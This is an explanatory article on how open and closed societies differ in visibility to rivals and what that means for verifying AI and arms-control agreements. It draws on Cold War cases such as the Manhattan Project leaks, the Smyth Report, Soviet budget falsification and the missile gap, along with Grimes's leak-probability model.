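# Unequal transparency between open and closed societies in monitoring technology programs

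## Why it matters that one rival is easier to watch

Governments differ greatly in how much outsiders can learn about their military and technical work. In an open society, the press, courts, legislature, markets and scientists can reveal what the government and companies are doing without asking permission. Newspapers investigate weapons programs, legislatures debate budgets in public, companies report to investors, and employees take complaints to reporters. A closed society can suppress most such disclosure and punish the people who make it. Real states fall somewhere between these two extremes.

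Unequal transparency caused problems for arms control throughout the Cold War. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described a "veritable glut" of military information in the United States: the defense secretary's annual report, budget documents, congressional hearings, and trade journals whose articles and advertisements discussed hardware in detail. Soviet publications contained almost nothing comparable. Much of the American material was speculative or politically slanted, and nobody could have read all of it, but it still gave Soviet intelligence a far more complete picture of American plans than American analysts could build of Soviet plans from Soviet sources.

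A similar imbalance affects proposals for the United States and China to limit, or at least declare, their work on the most powerful AI systems. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. If outsiders can see into one country much more easily than into the other, that confidence will be lopsided, and an AI agreement checked by outsiders might bind democracies more tightly than their rivals. Visibility may be worth having even without a deal. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argued that each side should see enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration.

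Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that Beijing favors AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. They say Americans will obey the rules because courts enforce treaties, while members of the Chinese Communist Party will make sure that China does not. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

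Both claims concern openness rather than democracy, and in AI the two go together less often than one might expect. Most leading American models are closed, meaning their makers keep the design secret, as the Associated Press noted, while Chinese companies promote models that anyone can download. Governments can also change how open a program is. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, an opinion piece, describes Washington using export controls to decide which American models reach the public, and China moving to require that its most capable models stay closed. Developers may publish a model and still withhold information about it. Concordia AI, a research group cited by The Korea Times, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release over the past year.

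Democracy still matters for monitoring because it affects what happens to people who disclose information without permission. When a Chinese laboratory posts its model online, outsiders learn something that the Chinese government is content for them to know. But a government that breaks an agreement will not volunteer the fact, so monitoring then depends on whether a reporter, a judge or a disgruntled engineer can reveal it anyway. An American company's secrecy about its methods does not determine whether they can.

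### The vocabulary of checking

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, whether or not an agreement exists. Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, said of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations of the 1970s, that the United States had a vital interest in tracking Soviet strategic forces with or without a treaty. Verification means judging from that information whether a party is keeping its promises. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described it as the evaluation and interpretation of raw data from the intelligence agencies.

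The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. A treaty can meet that standard even if small violations go undetected.

A state can do some monitoring without the other state's help by using national technical means. These are its own remote sensors, chiefly satellites and radars, which let it check compliance with a treaty without entering the other state's territory. The US-Soviet treaties used the term without defining it, and according to SIPRI neither side pressed for a clear definition. Cooperative measures are steps the monitored state takes so that others can check it, such as exchanging data, displaying equipment or admitting inspectors. The Congressional Research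 Service says American and Russian officials have drawn most of their information from national technical means. Since the 1980s, their treaties have also included data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state trying to show its compliance the Prover and the state examining the evidence the Verifier. In a mutual agreement, each country plays both parts. They also explain that satellites alone would not be enough to verify compliance with rules on AI. An image can show the rough scale of a data center, but the same chips can run almost any computation, and an analyst cannot tell from orbit which one they are running.

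The hardest cases involve undeclared activity: sites, equipment or work that a party has not reported and that inspectors have not heard about.

### Three effects of unequal visibility

Orland, an open society, and Corvia, a closed one, are imaginary rivals that are both building advanced AI. They are considering a treaty much like the one that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as a test case for the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computing power, and would let monitors follow it. Orland's openness affects this treaty through prior knowledge, detection and exposure, which people often conflate when arguing about AI agreements.

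Prior knowledge is what each side has learned before negotiations begin. Corvia's analysts read Orland's newspapers and company reports, so they know that Orland has twelve large data centers, who runs them and roughly what each is for. Orland's satellites have found nine such buildings in Corvia, and its analysts suspect there are more. This gap exists without a treaty. It gives Corvia an advantage in negotiations, because Corvia can propose a threshold knowing how it would constrain Orland, while Orland has to guess how a threshold would constrain Corvia. But Orland would learn more than Corvia from an exchange of declarations, so a treaty might well narrow the gap.

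Detection is the chance that someone discovers a given violation within a given time. Suppose each government is tempted to carry out one large training run in secret. In Orland, several hundred people would know about it, and any of them might talk to a reporter or a legislator. In Corvia, the same people would risk prison for talking. Using invented numbers, suppose the chance of discovery within a year is 80 percent in Orland and 20 percent in Corvia. Suppose also that a government gains 1 from a secret run that goes undiscovered and suffers a penalty of 3 if it is caught. Orland's expected return from cheating is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2, and Corvia's is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or +0.2. The same penalty therefore deters Orland but not Corvia. With these numbers, a penalty just over a quarter of the gain would deter Orland, but deterring Corvia would take a penalty more than four times the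 gain.

How far apart the real numbers are is disputed. SIPRI concluded in 1985 that the intelligence problems created by Soviet secrecy "seem to be exaggerated," and quoted former CIA director William Colby as saying that American intelligence had penetrated the screen around Soviet weapons over thirty years. Colby had reason to speak well of his old agency, and he was talking about missiles and bombers, which are easier to photograph than a computation. Still, this is evidence that a closed society can be much less opaque than its government wants.

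Dodge and Hochberg's argument about courts is related to detection but involves a separate mechanism. They argue that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during the Cold War, and such institutions would hold Orland to its word even if no Corvian spy were looking. Their other historical case concerns enforcement. They write that Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty were no secret, but the other parties lacked the political will to enforce its terms. Better detection would not have helped, because the penalty of 3 in the arithmetic above would still not have been imposed.

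The last effect is exposure, the information each side gives up by letting inspectors in. An inspector who comes to count chips may also learn where a military facility is vulnerable. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, the political scientists on whom Daley draws, used it to explain why arms control is rare. Exposure tends to hurt Corvia more. Harack and colleagues point out that the tradeoff would disappear if outside monitoring had already revealed everything an inspector might learn about a state by accident. Orland is already partway there, but Corvia is strong partly because others know little about it. SIPRI judged that President Eisenhower's 1955 offer of mutual overflights could have been dangerous to the Soviet Union, the weaker party at the time, for much the same reason.

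Orland has secrets too. Colby once doubted that Lockheed, the American aircraft maker, would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret design shop. Daley warns that a monitor confirming that an AI run stayed below the threshold might also learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work. An American company that publishes little could lose more from such a visit than a Chinese company that has already put its models and methods online.

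The three effects do not all favor the same side. Prior knowledge and detection favor Corvia, at least until a treaty changes what Orland knows, but exposure usually harms Corvia more than Orland. Evidence that Corvia knows a great deal about Orland does not show that it could break a treaty unnoticed, nor does its hatred of inspections show that it means to cheat.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

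A state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues remark that the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Proving that it lacks a capability is much harder. Corvia can open its declared data centers, hand over records, and introduce a team of engineers who give a convincing account of their work, but it cannot show that no other team exists elsewhere. Its laws do not help much either, since a government can publish a ban, even prosecute people under it, and still secretly order others to violate it.

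What Orland can do is look for a hidden program and find nothing. How much that is worth depends on how likely the search was to find something if it had been there. Suppose Orland starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance that Corvia has a hidden program. If a hidden program would come to light within a year with probability d, then after a quiet year the remaining chance that one exists is

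0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9].

If Corvia had a hidden program, Orland would have a 20 percent chance of detecting it each year, so a year without a detection lowers Orland's suspicion from 10 percent to about 8. Corvia would have an 80 percent chance of detecting one in Orland, so if it starts with the same suspicion, a year without a detection lowers it to about 2 percent. Orland would need a little over seven such years to be as reassured as Corvia is after one. It would probably need more, because this calculation treats each year as an independent test, and a site that stayed hidden this year is probably good at staying hidden.

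This is why the difficulty is greatest for a state with few independent sources of information about its rival. It also hurts the rival, if the rival is honest. Even if Corvia kept every promise, it would struggle to persuade anyone, because its reporters and whistleblowers do not exist or dare not speak, so a lack of reported violations is little evidence that it is complying. In Orland, where such people can speak, a lack of reported violations makes the country's claims more credible without any effort by its government.

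Harack and colleagues describe three ways verifiers cope with incomplete information in practice. Inspectors start from declarations, because a list of declared sites gives them a limited number of concrete claims to test. Monitoring agencies also look for omissions and inconsistencies in the other side's declarations, which may uncover cheating and may also discourage it. And where an activity needs an input that exists in a known quantity, inspectors can account for that input. If Orland is confident that Corvia owns a million advanced AI chips, and inspectors find 950,000 of them doing permitted work, then a hidden program has at most 50,000 to use.

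Testing declarations works about as well in Corvia as in Orland if inspectors get in. The other two methods depend on information that does not come from the state under inspection. Orland needs its own reasons to believe that the total is a million, and Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make the whole account misleading. They add that a country that puts money and engineers into its known factories has less of both for hidden ones. This helps Orland make a rough estimate, but not an accurate count.

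Some doubt remains, and governments have to decide how much of it they can accept. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' figures. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that would have needed the inspections. Daley expects the same dispute over AI ("We will not prove the negative," he writes), with the added problem that a monitor may discover a forbidden training run only after the model exists and someone has copied it, too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

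Openness also makes this decision harder because more people must accept the evidence. SIPRI observed that in Moscow only a few people near the top had to be satisfied with it. An American president needed two-thirds of the Senate, and any unconvinced faction could take its doubts to the press. The chapter rated this asymmetry as considerably more important than the difference in published information. An open state like Orland therefore has less evidence about its rival and must convince many more people with it.

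## How open societies reveal their technology programs

Most disclosure in an open society is routine. Officials, companies and scientists publish information because a legislature, an investor or a colleague needs it, and foreign governments can read it too.

Open societies usually reveal their technology programs first through budgets. To get money, an American agency has to tell Congress what it plans to build, and it normally names the program and gives the cost for the coming year. Officials then defend the request at hearings, where skeptical legislators ask about delays and failures that the agency would rather not discuss. Congress can also fund work in secret. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, pioneered or refined "black" budgets and minimal notification to Congress, and later secret programs copied these practices, according to the Federation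 of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*.

Procurement notices tend to be more technical, because an agency that wants companies to compete for a contract has to describe what it wants to buy. The Pentagon also announces its larger contracts as it awards them, usually with the contractor, the price and the location of the work, so a patient reader can work out which factories are building what.

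Publicly traded companies must report to shareholders every quarter, and they have to disclose a large loss even if the work behind it is secret. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified program in its aeronautics division. It did not name the program, but anyone could learn that it existed, was large and was in trouble. Quarterly reports also show spending by American AI companies.

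Lawsuits reveal programs more slowly, and governments seldom make these disclosures voluntarily. In 1994 former workers at a Nevada air base sued the government, alleging that burning toxic waste there had made them ill. The government had long refused to acknowledge the base. The suit failed, but to block it, President Clinton had to sign an order exempting the Air Force's "operating location near Groom Lake" from disclosing pollution data, which put the base's existence on the public record.

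Reporters and insiders can reveal what no agency, company or court would release, but their timing and accuracy are unpredictable.

### Scientific papers, and what their absence reveals

Scientists publish to get credit for their discoveries, often in enough detail for a competitor to repeat the work. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a paper in a Cambridge journal on how to calculate critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the Stanford historian explained that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the paper to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. Germany invaded the Soviet Union before they could publish the result. Peierls and his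 colleague Otto Frisch built on the same paper in the secret memorandum that led to the British bomb project.

Georgy Flyorov (often spelled Flerov), a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split on their own, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, according to a 1995 review in *The New York Review of Books* of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

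Flyorov could learn something from the lack of nuclear papers only because American physicists had previously published so many. If they had always kept their work secret, a year without papers would have looked like any other year. Even so, he could have been wrong, because American physicists might have dropped nuclear research for other war work, as most Soviet physicists had. Nor could he tell from the missing papers how large the project was, which methods it used or how far it had got.

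Accounts of the episode often exaggerate its consequences. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* moves straight from the letter to Flyorov's recall from the front in 1943, although it adds that intelligence had by then confirmed the Western work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Spies probably mattered more than the letter. A British government report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. Holloway says Stalin signed a directive on 28 September 1942 to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible, after further intelligence arrived about German work.

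General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let newspapers near the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford print social notes about employees because he thought banning all mention of the sites would make local people curious. He explained this in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945), which described for the general public the enormous engineering effort that had produced the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth was a Princeton physicist who had worked on the early stages of the project. In June, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, he had asked the director of Princeton University Press to rent the government a plant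 to print 5,000 copies of a top secret book.

According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, scientists wanted the Smyth Report because they thought citizens of a democracy needed the facts, while the Army wanted it to set the limits of what people could say. Groves allowed Smyth to describe which methods of producing bomb material had worked, and roughly how, because he expected newspapers to work that out anyway, but he held back the details. Critics objected at the time that he had released the more useful information, since a country that knew which methods worked would have a roadmap and its scientists would discover the details along the way.

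The Smyth Report's critics had a point, but the Soviet Union already had better sources. By the summer of 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was spying for Moscow, and had decided to follow the American route. The New York Review of Books lists the report among the secret and public sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possible methods, without trying to separate their effects. The report's advantage was probably that more people could use it. In 1942 Kurchatov could not show his colleagues the British intelligence he had received, but a published book could go to any engineer who needed it. The state railway publishing house issued the Russian translation, *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (1946), and the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read a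 copy in a prison camp.

Soviet readers also noticed what the Americans deleted. The August edition of the Smyth Report said that an unforeseen effect called "poisoning," in which fission products interfere with the chain reaction, had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and someone removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton published in September. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but when the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined their version in 1948, he found the missing sentence in it, word for word. Somebody in Moscow had evidently compared the editions, and the deletion showed which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. A reader of Wellerstein's blog later found that the sentence had also remained in a British edition and a 1947 American reprint.

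### Programs that open states hid

Open societies can keep some programs secret for years. These three American examples lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Program | Start | Official disclosure | Time hidden | What came out earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | August 1945 | 3 years | Stray newspaper stories and extensive Soviet espionage |
| F-117 stealth attack aircraft | November 1978 | November 1988 | 10 years | The defense secretary confirmed stealth research in 1980 |
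| National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites | September 1961 | September 1992 | 31 years | A 1971 newspaper report and a 1973 Senate report that named it by mistake |

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. In the Army history *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*, Stewart (2023) says that neither Germany nor Japan knew of it until the bombs fell. Yet the project's official history counted more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, most of them accidental, the Federation of American Scientists reports. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons comparing the energy in uranium 235 with the power of God, and investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Chicago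 Bible college.

The worst press leak of the Manhattan Project came in March 1944, when John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, wrote about a "mystery city" he had heard of on vacation in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article. Raper named Los Alamos, estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000 and identified the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its head. He also passed on rumors of huge explosions and of a beam Oppenheimer was building to stop the engines of German planes. An officer at Los Alamos thought Raper had combined local gossip with an entry in *Who's Who*. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wartime press censorship was voluntary and could not stop the article, but officials kept *Time* magazine from following it up.

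Wellerstein concludes that the secrecy depended partly on luck. The pieces of information were available, and Germany and Japan do not seem to have put them together, but the Soviet Union did, with the help of spies. By early 1945 Soviet intelligence officers knew more about the bomb than most members of Congress.

The other two programs show that an official disclosure date can be misleading. The government admitted in 1980 that it was working on stealth, but it hid the resulting aircraft by flying it at night from a remote base in Nevada. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of the supposed stealth fighter that looked nothing like the real one. The National Reconnaissance Office, by contrast, was secret mainly in a legal sense after the Senate's mistake in 1973. Officials refused to confirm its existence for another nineteen years, but anyone in Moscow or Washington could read about it in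 the newspapers.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

The more people who know a secret, and the longer they have to keep it, the more likely it is to come out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. David Robert Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, wanted to show that supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would have collapsed long ago. He assumed that the participants try to keep the secret, that one leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose it, and that outsiders never discover it by themselves. If *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance *L* that it has come out after *t* years is

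φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the *N* people exposes the secret in a given year. The second formula gives the cumulative chance over time.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program after about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, lasted 25 years after penicillin became the known cure. The FBI's use of unsound forensic science came out six years after one of its scientists began complaining to his superiors. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that. The resulting values, per person per year, were 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ for PRISM, 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ for Tuskegee and 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ for the FBI.

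Suppose 5,000 people keep a secret for ten years. At the lowest rate, φ is about 0.020, so *L* is 1 − e^(−0.20), or about 18 percent. At the FBI's rate, φ is about 0.71 and *L* is more than 99.9 percent. The model can therefore support very different conclusions about a program of this size, depending on which scandal the rate comes from.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes had considered secrets whose keepers gradually die, and his graphs showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes had treated the number of people left at the end as if it had applied all along. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced *t*φ with the sum of φ over time, written as an integral:

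*L* = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ φ(*t*) d*t*)

When the number of people stays constant, this gives the same answer as before, so the 18 percent stands.

The yearly formula also behaves oddly for very large groups. Because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the formula never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, even if millions of people know. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same rate per person but counted in weeks, and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. With yearly counting, the same plot would take just over three years to reach 95 percent. For 5,000 people at the lowest rate, the choice between weeks and years barely matters.

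The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because all three secrets came out and Grimes had no data on secrets that people kept. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also objected that the numbers of people involved were guesses and that every case was American. Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make his rates too high, but said he had deliberately lowered them by overcounting participants, for instance by assuming that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about PRISM. These two errors push the rates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

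Grimes's lowest rate gives a 71 percent chance that the Manhattan Project, with 130,000 people over three years, would be exposed, but the public learned nothing until the government told them. One such case would not refute the model. However, the 1,500 recorded leaks among those 130,000 people imply that each person let something slip roughly a thousand times more often than that rate would suggest. Exposure also required someone to understand what they had heard, be able to publish it and choose to do so, which rarely happened. Grimes's *p* combines all of these steps, including the leak itself.

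The rate at which people expose secrets in open societies cannot be applied to closed ones. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors who ignored him, and the scandal broke only when his complaints reached people outside the Bureau. A closed society can punish such whistleblowers more severely and can also prevent newspapers and courts from acting on what they say. If, for illustration, those two obstacles made exposure a hundred times less likely, the chance that 5,000 people would expose a secret in ten years would fall from 18 percent to 0.2 percent. Soviet experience suggests that the drop could be large. Holloway says that by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb in one way or another, many of them miners and builders who had no need to know its purpose. When he researched the project's history decades later, nothing about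 it had appeared in the Soviet Union.

The rates also suggest that open societies may be harder to monitor than people assume. The example of the imaginary Orland assumed an 80 percent chance of exposing a secret AI training run within a year if several hundred people knew about it. For 500 people, Grimes's lowest rate gives a chance of 0.2 percent, and the rate from the FBI case gives 11 percent. Grimes meant his rates as lower bounds, and AI engineers who change employers often may be less discreet than intelligence officers. Still, to reach 80 percent, each person would have to be about thirteen times as likely to expose the secret as the people in the FBI case.

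## How closed states hide their programs, and what hiding costs them

American agencies had to classify information to keep it secret. In the Soviet Union, according to the University of Warwick's *Secrecy and the Soviet State* (2023), everything was secret unless the government authorized its disclosure, and nobody below a handful of top officials had a right to know anything. In *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017), the economic historian Mark Harrison used Soviet archives to show how this worked in practice. He traces the system to a code of silence that the Bolsheviks brought with them from the revolutionary underground and called "conspirativeness."

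The Soviet state owned the factories and the printing presses, so there were no shareholders to inform and no independent trade journals. Glavlit, the censorship office, cleared what went into print, and for decades it kept its own name out of books. Harrison lists two famines and the size of military spending after the Second World War among the facts the system successfully concealed.

Soviet censors could keep a weapons plant out of the newspapers, but thousands of people still had to live beside it. Bomb designers therefore worked in closed cities such as Arzamas-16, which was named after a real town some distance away. Baltic Worlds (2010) found that most of these cities had factories under the Ministry for Medium Machinery, a bland name for the department that ran the nuclear industry.

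In 1988 the chief Soviet cartographer, Viktor Yashchenko, admitted that his office had also been falsifying maps for fifty years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow to Place Nation on Right Road After Faking Maps*, mapmakers had moved roads and rivers by miles and left out some towns to deceive the country's enemies. Time's *Which Way to Lenin's Tomb?* reported that he blamed the "spy mania" of the 1930s. Even officials with clearance could not rely on their maps. Baltic Worlds compared a classified 1975 army map of Latvia with a satellite image and found that the map omitted an air base and the settlement beside it. By 1988 American satellites had been photographing the country for 28 years, so the public maps were probably misleading Soviet hikers more than the Americans who chose military targets.

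Soviet leaders falsified the defense budget in two periods, both times because of arms control. In 1930 they wanted to join disarmament talks in Geneva and decided to lie about their spending, which was growing fast. They returned to true figures in 1936, once hopes for disarmament had collapsed. The second falsification began in the late 1950s or early 1960s, around the time Soviet-American arms control discussions did. Those discussions never really stopped, so there was never a good time to admit the true figures. For 1980 the government claimed to have spent 17.1 billion rubles on defense, which Harrison notes was less than the population spent on sugar and sweets in state shops. SIPRI estimated 48.7 billion and the CIA 94 billion.

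Officials also kept secrets from each other. Defense factories withheld their production costs from the ministry that bought their weapons, although the law tied prices to costs. Weapons designers used secrecy to fend off customers and competitors.

The Soviet Union staged displays that misled foreign observers. At the 1955 Aviation Day display, the same ten Bison heavy bombers seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Observers thought they had seen at least twenty and, allowing for aircraft under repair, concluded that the Soviet Union might own forty. The state also covered up failures. When a new missile exploded at the Tyuratam test range in October 1960 and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the rocket forces, Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts became suspicious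 partly because an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the range from Moscow and from the city where the missile's designers worked.

### The case for secrecy

Soviet leaders had a serious argument for secrecy. For most of the 1950s, American bombers could reach Soviet cities from bases in Europe and Asia, while the main Soviet bombers could reach North America only on one-way missions. An accurate map of Soviet bases would have helped the United States destroy them, whereas the Soviet Union could do much less with a map of American ones. Soviet diplomats said that inspection should follow disarmament, because inspecting weapons both sides intended to keep was just legalized espionage.

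Nikita Khrushchev gave a franker reason in the memoirs he dictated after losing power. He said foreign inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak, and that this might have encouraged an attack.

China makes a similar argument today. Its officials say that transparency about intentions and policy matters more than transparency about numbers, and they point to China's promise, made on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. They add that openness must not reduce anyone's security and that the countries with the largest arsenals should disclose first. On this view, equal disclosure favors states with large arsenals. A state with thousands of warheads loses little by giving the total, since no attacker could destroy them all, but a state with two hundred would be telling an enemy how many it had to find.

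The argument about numbers is sound for a small arsenal, but the argument about intentions is much weaker. Outsiders cannot verify a no-first-use promise, and a government can abandon one within hours, while building several hundred missiles takes years. The argument about numbers also fits China less well as its arsenal grows. China does not publish the size of its stockpile, but the Pentagon estimated that it had warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024.

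A state that only wants to protect its weapons from attack can stay silent about them. Khrushchev had few missiles but wanted his enemies to believe he had many, so he boasted. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

### How American estimates filled the gap

The first overestimate concerned bombers. In 1956 American intelligence projected that Soviet units would have about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears, both new heavy bombers, by the middle of 1957. The CIA memo *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (May 1957) put the real numbers at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, and cast doubt on the agency's forecast of about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, a White House aide, the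 1957 estimate forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, and the 1958 estimate forecast 100 to 200. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War.

By then the worry had moved to missiles. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, wrote in *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (Kent, 1961) that his analysts monitored Soviet test firings and had photographed the test range. They were therefore sure that the Soviet Union had an ICBM, knew roughly how it worked and believed they had detected virtually every successful launch, but they did not know how many missiles were ready for use.

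*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an internal CIA history, describes how the agencies forecast the size of the Soviet missile force anyway. Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts assumed that the military would deploy it widely. The low end of the forecast was what one factory could produce, and the high end was what two could. The forecasts below date from early 1960, and the actual numbers come from later analysis.

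| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the real number.

Secrecy made these errors possible, but it did not determine their direction. In the next estimate, in August 1960, the Army and Navy forecast 200 Soviet missiles for mid-1963, the CIA director 400 and the Air Force 700, all from the same evidence. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Air Force, which had the highest figures, was also the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. British analysts had produced lower, more accurate numbers from much the same intelligence.

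The agencies also had evidence that they were wrong. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that nobody had identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. A working group then examined about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and calculated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers, who ought to have left traces. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the traces. Large parts of the Soviet Union were still unphotographed, and the two sides disagreed about how likely the United States was to have detected such a force.

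In 1961, satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, settled the question of whether the missile gap was real. Penkovskiy told the CIA that it was a hoax. In September the Air Force's intelligence chief still believed that about 50 Soviet missile launchers had been operational in the middle of the year, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), but there had been only four.

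### What secrecy cost at home

The Soviet government spent a great deal of effort handling its own secrets. In the files of the Lithuanian KGB from 1954 to 1982, about a third of the paperwork recorded the movement of other secret paperwork. Harrison warns that the KGB may not have been typical. But ordinary ministries had to follow the same rules. In 1948 the government issued instructions for handling "secret" and "top secret" documents but marked the instructions "top secret," so officials cleared only for "secret" documents faced severe punishment for breaking rules they could not read.

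The locations of Soviet labor camps were a state secret, and Stalin had raised the penalties for careless disclosure. But a camp commandant could not order food or receive a delivery without telling somebody where the camp was. Frightened officials wrote to their superiors and set up working groups, which spent years on the problem without adopting a solution. The camps kept running because people found ways around the law.

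Secrecy also caused duplicated work. During the bomb project, Igor Kurchatov had physicists work out results without telling them that Soviet spies had already obtained the answers. Some of this was useful because it showed whether the stolen information was correct. Weapons designers who hid their projects from one another also repeated work, but without this benefit, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

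Secrecy may have done the most harm by keeping Soviet leaders from knowing their own country's position. When Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to publish the real defense budget in the late 1980s, officials could not work out what it was. Factories sold weapons to the military at prices far below cost, and the state made up the difference through hidden subsidies that no one could quickly add up. The officials' first total was too small to be believable. Oleg Beliakov, the party secretary for the defense industry, suggested inventing a better number. In 1989 Gorbachev announced 77.3 billion rubles, which Western experts also doubted. Harrison concludes that from Leonid Brezhnev's time, and perhaps from Khrushchev's, no Soviet leader knew what the country spent on defense.

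Harrison sees the same problem in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In remarks published by ScienceBlog, he argued that President Putin kept his freedom of action by planning in complete secrecy, but as a result sent in soldiers who thought they were on an exercise and convinced himself that he could win in three days. Harrison still considers secrecy rational for the rulers, who accepted a less competent regime in return for a more secure one.

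### Whether the bluff paid

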